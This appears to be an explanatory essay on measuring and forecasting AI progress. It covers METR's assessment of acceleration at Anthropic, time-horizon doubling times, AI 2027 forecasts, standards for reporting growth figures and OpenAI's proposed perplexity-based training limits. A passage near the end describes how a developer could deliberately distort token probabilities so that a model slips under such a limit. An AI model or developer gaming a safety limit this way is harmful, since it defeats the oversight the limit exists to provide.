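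The main public evidence of a speedup is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, which covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in progress, with the Claude Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it overstates the speedup if a point near the top of the index represents less progress than a point lower down.

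METR saw much more than the index. Anthropic shared data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, benchmark scores for internal models and its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and it let METR interview staff. Anthropic also had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the cuts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

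METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Outsiders can check the 1.9x figure against the published chart, but they have to trust METR for the wider conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The estimate is weakest on how much of the speedup AI caused. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI.

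Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress can also speed up because it has become easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up a new source of gains. This would look the same on a chart of scores as doubling the research effort.

The distinction matters because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. As Cotra (2026) summarizes the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic already has.

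Other ways of estimating the multiplier measure different things. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In July, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That estimate is for individual productivity, which is different from both code output and the company's overall progress.

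The ratio of METR's doubling times, seven months divided by 3.6, is also about 1.9, but its match with the multiplier is a coincidence of dates. The seven months describe 2019 to 2025, while METR's comparison period for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already growing much faster. Doubling every 3.6 months would be only about 0.8 times as fast as the 89-day doubling since 2024 on version 1.1. The two measures also cover different models, because the horizon trend comes mostly from public releases across the industry and the AECI includes one company's internal models.

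Even if the doubling time had truly halved, that alone would not be enough to identify the cause. Suppose, for simplicity, that the speed of progress is the square root of the product of research labor and computing power. If AI quadruples research labor while computing power stays the same, the speed doubles. If computing power quadruples and AI contributes nothing, the speed also doubles. The doubling time halves in both cases, but only the first has a research multiplier above 1.

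The length of the horizon doesn't answer the question either. METR explains that to turn a horizon into a speedup, a researcher would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand when they use a model with a given horizon on a task of a given length. That requires records such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools, which a chart of horizons doesn't include.

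## How well have forecasts built on these growth rates done?

Forecasters turn a growth rate into a date by counting the doublings between today's value and a threshold, then multiplying by the doubling time. Most forecasts made this way in 2025 and early 2026 underestimated progress. The best-known scenario of fast progress overestimated it, although its forecasters have since moved their estimate back toward the original date.

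### From a doubling time to a date

For a current horizon h, a threshold H and a doubling time of T months, the wait is:

months = T × log₂(H ÷ h)

METR counts 167 working hours as one month of work. If the horizon is 17 hours in spring 2026, a one-month horizon is 9.8 times as long, or 3.3 doublings away. Those doublings would take 23 months at seven months each, ending in spring 2028, or 12 months at 3.6 months each, ending in spring 2027.

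The starting value is uncertain too. METR regards anything above 16 hours on its old task suite as unreliable, so 17 hours is already past the limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, measured at about 12 hours, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Moving from one end of it to the other changes the date by more than a year at either rate:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to one month | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
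|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 14 months |
| 17 hours | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |

With exponential growth, an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more the further away the threshold is, while the effect of an error in the starting value doesn't depend on that distance. By November 2026, when Faisal reported a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's enlarged suite, the threshold was only two doublings away. Those would take about 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower.

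### METR, Greenblatt and Cotra

In a 2025 paper, METR projected a one-month horizon in 2030 by extending its long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. In METR's note on the method's limits, one of the main authors counts that date among the paper's most important results. According to the note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, a doubling every 3.5 months.

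Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from then would put the horizon at eight hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2028, so the reported 40 hours came about 16 months early. For the horizon to take until 2030 to reach one month, the doubling time would now have to lengthen to about 18 months.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt found it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that the fast growth earlier in the year might have been a one-time bump from o3. He forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years or so, which put a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

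On Greenblatt's path, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of 40 hours. But METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes on the new tasks, and the same growth from that level gives 24 hours. Measured in doublings, METR's revision therefore accounts for a little under half of the miss.

Cotra made her forecast on January 14, 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. At slightly less than two doublings a year, the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even if time horizons doubled only every seven months after February, the record would reach about 35 hours by the end of December.

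In March she revised her guess for the end of the year to above 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That now looks like an overcorrection. At 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in late November would grow to about 52 by the end of the year, which is closer to the top of her original range than to her March guess.

### AI 2027 and shrinking doubling times

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. That was the group's modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were somewhat later because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median, the date by which the group thought this outcome more likely than not.

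The group also expected superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time. Then n doublings take 4 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months. Starting from 17 hours, the choice of r has these effects:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | One month of work | 125 years of work | Infinite horizon |
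|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exponential) | 13 months | 55 months | Never |
| 95% | 12 months | 41 months | 80 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 31 months | 40 months |

The assumption barely affects the one-month threshold, but it moves the 125-year threshold by two years. The last column doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model with a one-second horizon would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months if its next doubling took four months. The pseudonymous writer titotal raised this kind of objection to the AI 2027 timeline model in 2025, arguing that much of what readers credited to the data came from the assumed shape of the curve.

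The argument for shrinking doubling times is that an AI as general as a person would have no upper limit on task length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. In Cotra's version, few tasks are inherently a year long because people can usually split a long project into parts that take weeks, so an AI that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

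Neither argument shows when the doubling time should start to shrink. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Greenblatt estimated a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would halve his 170-day doubling time before models could do one-month tasks at 80% reliability. He reported that Kokotajlo's estimate was about 35%.

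Kokotajlo, Lifland and others later built a successor, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, time horizons grow with effective compute. A parameter called the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor sets how much larger or smaller a multiple of effective compute each doubling needs than the one before. At 1 the multiple stays the same, and below 1 it shrinks. According to METR's note, changing this parameter can move the Automated Coder's arrival anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

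Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons this way has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to anchor the model, AI revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. For uplift, they subtract 1, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, and extrapolate the doubling time of the result. An engineer who goes from 1.5 times normal speed to twice normal speed has doubled the gain from AI, from 0.5 to 1.

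### Scoring AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added that data up to July suggested about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

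The score also depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions, which they considered a worse method, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Naam judges the scenario much more harshly. At 80% success, it implied time horizons 111 times as long as he estimated for work inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as he estimated for work inside Google. Much of that gap comes from comparing tidy benchmark tasks with messier work inside companies, so it is stronger evidence against using time horizons to forecast automation than against the forecast growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

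The forecasters have moved their dates repeatedly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

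The change was mainly due to METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7x speedup due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

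They used several methods to reach 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. An exponential fitted to self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speedup, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the median later.

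Keeping only the matching futures makes the forecast depend on a small, unusual part of the model's range. The forecast therefore also depends on the 1.7x being right, which is uncertain because METR's range is wide. Several of the routes also share evidence, either Anthropic's figures or people's reports of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker support than it first appears.

### Todd's scorecard

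In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
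| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
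| Run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd was more bullish than most on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Revenue is the only area where he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for frontier companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

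Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach one month by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require it to double every 96 days. It doubled about every 90 days between GPT-5, at 25 minutes, and April 2026, when it reached three hours, though METR's change of tasks probably accounts for some of that growth. It would now have to double about every three and a half months to reach one month by 2028.

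The largest apparent miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath and an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also close on a test of machine learning research, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. Todd's August 2025 forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% this group expected for 2025.

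### Where the errors came from

Todd attributes part of his error to not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. This mistake resembles exponential growth bias and may have affected other forecasters, but nobody has tested that. Todd's rule works only for low scores, because no score can pass 100%. In log-odds, the unit behind Epoch AI's index, going from 10% to 20% is the same step as going from 50% to 69%. FrontierMath's rise from 40% to 94% in nine months was about four such steps.

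METR, Greenblatt and Cotra avoided this mistake by working in doubling times and doing the arithmetic correctly, but the growth rates they used were too slow. METR fitted its trend to data from 2019 onward, while Greenblatt and Cotra knew about the faster recent growth but gave it only partial weight. Todd says he did the same, often putting his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The superforecasters' $90 billion was also modest by recent standards. It amounts to 3x growth from the $30 billion run rate at the start of 2026, which is about the same as growth in 2024 and well below the 4.7x of 2025.

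Giving the most recent data full weight would not have worked either. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on version 1.1 of METR's tasks in November 2025. The three growth rates that METR fitted to that suite give very different horizons a year later:

| Fitting window | Yearly multiple | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 6.9x | 37 hours |
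| Since 2024 | 17x | 91 hours |

The forecast from the middle window came closest to the reported horizon of about 40 hours. The longest window gave half that figure, and the shortest gave more than double. This is one comparison across two task suites, and the 40-hour figure is itself rough, so it doesn't show that a window of about three years is generally best.

*METR Time Horizons*, the early-2026 post that put growth at 10x a year, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. Until then, developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is also 10x a year, which suggests no slowdown yet. But the rise from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours is only 7.5x.

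## How should forecasters and laboratories report growth?

Many misreadings of AI growth figures start with a correct number published without context. A doubling time of 3.6 months, for example, means little to a reader who doesn't know which years, models and tasks it covers. Regulators faced the same problem with business figures long before AI, and parts of their solution also work well here.

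### Existing rules

Public companies often report figures that accounting standards don't define, such as daily active users or net customer additions. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2020), the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed what it generally expects companies to disclose with such a figure when managers discuss results in a filing. The company should define the figure, explain how it calculates it, and say why investors and managers find it useful. It should also consider disclosing any estimates or assumptions behind the figure.

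A company that changes its method should consider explaining how the new calculation differs, why it changed, and how the change affects both new and old figures. If the effect is large, the SEC suggests recalculating the old figures with the new method.

The SEC's approach would have prevented the confusion of autumn 2026, when OpenAI's run rate seemed to fall from nearly $70 billion to $50 billion because two reports used different accounting methods. OpenAI would have reported both figures together, along with July's figure under the new method, so that readers could see how much of the 70% growth came from sales.

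The SEC lets companies judge which details matter to investors. Its guidance covers filings, so it doesn't apply to a growth rate that a chief executive mentions at a developer conference.

Official statisticians label annualized figures, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis does when it describes GDP growth "at an annual rate". But readers also need the quarterly change beside the annualized rate, as the American and German figures for the second quarter of 2020 showed.

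For AI capabilities, the closest equivalents are the practices of individual organizations. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. Such a checklist helps an evaluator trust a developer's information, but it doesn't determine what either should tell the public.

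### Good and poor examples

Epoch AI states its main finding on training compute in one line, with the quantity, the starting date, the yearly multiple and a 90% interval. A reader still has to look up which models count as frontier. For falling prices, where the rate depends heavily on the performance level, Epoch AI gives a range of 9x to 900x a year instead of an average.

METR links its raw data and analysis code from its time horizon page, keeps results from the old and new task suites separate, and dates every change, including the correction of its software error in March 2026. It also warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. A 2026 copy of the page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without an estimate. Such omissions matter because a trend line through record-setting models can shift if one of the records is missing.

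A claim can include most of the right details and still mislead. When Epoch AI reported a 90% acceleration in its Capabilities Index, it gave the month the acceleration began, the two periods it compared and an uncertainty range for each model's score. But readers could not tell from the claim that the earlier period included an unusually slow year after GPT-4.

Lifland and colleagues present their forecast much more carefully in the text than in the title. They warn that their model may contain errors, give their earlier forecast beside the new one, and write that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second half of the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition and refers to a different event.

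Naam's ratio between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones is 33 when he compares the same models, but 133 when he compares OpenAI's figure with his estimate for the best model available on September 1. Both can be right, so anyone who repeats one should name the models compared.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) is a poorer example. It explains an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth", although exponential growth has a constant growth rate. It then attributes to METR the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but METR had measured how long tasks take people, not how good AI is.

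### A checklist

The table lists nine things to report with a growth figure. "Established" means a regulator, statistics office or evaluator already follows the practice routinely, although nobody enforces it for AI in general.

| What to report | Misreading it would prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts, including which models or tasks | A reader takes 5x growth in the largest language models' training compute for growth in all AI computing power | Established |
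| The fitting window and the number of data points | A reader compares seven months with 3.6 months and concludes that progress doubled in speed, though the figures cover different years | Window established, number of points a proposal |
| The level beside the rate | A reader hears that growth in chip sales fell from 6x to 2.5x a year and thinks companies sold fewer chips | Established in official statistics |
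| The rate in two units, with its interval | A reader adds the same amount every year and guesses far too low, or takes a rough estimate for an exact one | Intervals established, second unit a proposal |
| A labeled axis, with a linear version for general readers | A reader takes a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 for 500 | Labels established, linear version a proposal |
| Old and new tests run on the same models | A reader mistakes the effect of new tasks for faster progress | Established at METR |
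| Raw scores | A reader thinks a model with a horizon 2.6 times as long is 2.6 times as able, though it completed 75% of the tasks instead of 66% | Established at METR, a proposal for developers |
| Actual figures beside annualized ones | A reader believes that Anthropic grew 80-fold in a quarter in which its revenue tripled | Established in filings, a proposal for announcements |
| At least two curves in any extrapolation | A reader thinks the data alone produced a date that came mostly from the choice of curve | Proposal |

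The linear chart should accompany the logarithmic one, not replace it, because the Covid-19 chart experiments found strengths in each.

Retesting is the most expensive item. The useful comparison between an old and a new test suite comes from models in the middle of the range, because both suites can measure them. The newest models solve nearly everything in the old suite, and the earliest solve almost nothing in the new one. METR made this comparison by retesting two versions of GPT-4.

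Forecasters who extrapolate a trend should show two curves, one with a fixed doubling time and one that lets the doubling time change. In Jonas Moss's analysis of METR's data, the two curves reach a one-month time horizon ten months apart. Giving both dates shows readers how much the forecast depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

A figure can pass all nine items and still measure the wrong thing. Nguyen and Fithian raised validity questions about time horizons, including whether the tasks resemble real work and whether human time is a good yardstick for them.

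### Who should do what

Only laboratories can report how they calculated a run rate, whether they trained a model on tasks like those in the test, and how their models perform on employees' real work. They should publish those details with their figures. When they change a method, they should give results under both the old and the new. Naam thinks that OpenAI has set the standard by publishing how often its agents succeed at internal tasks, and that Google is starting to follow. He criticizes Anthropic for releasing less, and wants companies to compete over how much they disclose.

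Evaluators are responsible for the tests, so they should retest, report raw scores and make corrections. They should also put the most important details inside the chart image. Witkin describes how people post and repost screenshots of METR's graph, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. These screenshots omit the explanations on METR's website, but they would include a label inside the chart, such as "software tasks, 50% success, human time".

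Forecasters should keep their old forecasts visible, state the conditions each forecast depends on, and say whether a date is a median or the single most likely year. They should also decide in advance which version of a test they will use to judge the forecast, since METR's change of tasks accounts for a little under half of the error in Greenblatt's forecast.

Journalists usually can't rerun an analysis, but they can keep its dates, its unit and the word "annualized" in their reports. They can also check a doubling time against a yearly multiple with one line of arithmetic. Before writing that a trend has accelerated, they should check whether the old and new figures cover the same period and the same tests.

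### One claim rewritten

The claim from Coast FM's article, that AI is getting twice as good about every seven months, could become:

METR estimates that the length of software tasks the best AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people need for it.

A note under the chart could carry the rest:

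> METR's central estimate is a doubling every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), or 6.9x a year (4.8x to 10.6x). Since 2019 the doubling time has been 196 days, or 3.6x a year. METR's earlier set of tasks gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours (5.3 to 66). The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

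The first sentence replaces "good" with the quantity METR measured, and adds the starting date and success rate. The note gives the level, the interval, the second unit, another fitting window and the result on the old tasks. A newspaper could use METR's public data to add the number of models in the trend and the share of tasks each one completed. The claim doesn't need a second curve because it contains no forecast.

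The rewritten version also changes the reported doubling time. The original article gave seven months, METR's estimate from a year earlier. METR's estimate for the years since 2023 was shorter, so the article understated the speed of doubling as well as overstating what was doubling.

### Objections

Readers may skip a claim that comes with nine qualifications, so most of the details belong in a note or a caption. But a more accurate claim doesn't have to be longer. "Anthropic tripled its revenue in a quarter" is as short as a headline about 80-fold growth and needs no explanation. The students in Schonger and Sele's experiment came much closer to the right answer with "doubling every three days" than with "26% a day", which is only slightly shorter.

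A single headline number is also useful. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", and a table of separate test scores would probably not have had that effect. An abstract number is easier to grasp when it is compared with the improvement between two models that readers have used. When Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index, it put the average gain at about 0.6 units a year and compared that with the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

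Secrecy is harder to solve. Laboratories withhold figures because rivals would learn from them, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, and readers then have to trust the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity data that it had previously kept private, accepting the competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic responded with its own twelve days later. OpenAI wanted to use perplexity for more than reporting.

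### When a measure becomes a limit

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining alone.

If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. The average loss over n tokens of text that the model hasn't seen is the log-perplexity:

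log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in next-token prediction drives most advances in AI, and that developers should adopt it as a shared measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. The article calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity can't fall below 1, so they must be log-perplexities. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a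 model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45% or more.

Pachocki also proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on laboratories to agree on limits of this kind, with safeguards before each step up.

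METR's analysis of the new data follows much of the checklist. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, state that the data cover 13 models and come from a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. They left one unreleased model out of the fit and marked it with a hollow square on their chart.

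Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. Starting from 0.8 in November 2026, the recent slope reaches that range in the summer of 2027, while the earlier slope takes until 2031 or 2032. The recent slope is based on less than a year of releases, and the earlier one covers a period in which OpenAI improved its models mostly by other means.

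That earlier period also shows the main weakness of perplexity as a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored better than either. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly notes that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

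Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would not affect. He predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their log-perplexity and release date. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Developers would probably move effort into reinforcement learning, which would shrink the effect.

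Laboratories are also hard to compare because each one cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. One divides the passage into 120 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the other divides it into 160 and has a loss of 0.75. Only the second would break a limit of 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

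A developer could also worsen its score deliberately. Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z, would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could have its model give a probability of e^−50 to one token in every hundred, which would add 0.5 to the average loss and raise a true loss of 0.7 to about 1.2. An outside tester who saw the loss on each token would notice this trick, but Ivanov suspects less obvious ones exist.

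Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, all of it code, and recent models may have been trained more on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Ivanov found that code, web pages and other text gave nearly the same results for open models, which weakens the objection about code but doesn't address the small sample.

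Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and he stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to Lorica, the post warns that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also spend the wait finding better ways to train.

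The case for perplexity is strongest when the alternative is a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would miss. Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. Neither point resolves Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning, and Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements" beside perplexity. A workable limit would need at least one other measurement that covers the second stage of training, and an outside tester to run every laboratory's models on the same text.

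The requirements are lighter when scores are only reported. Mowshowitz argues that laboratories' scores don't need to be comparable at first, because readers most need to know how a company's score changes from one model to the next. A company that only publishes its score also has less reason to distort it than one whose next model depends on keeping the score above a threshold.
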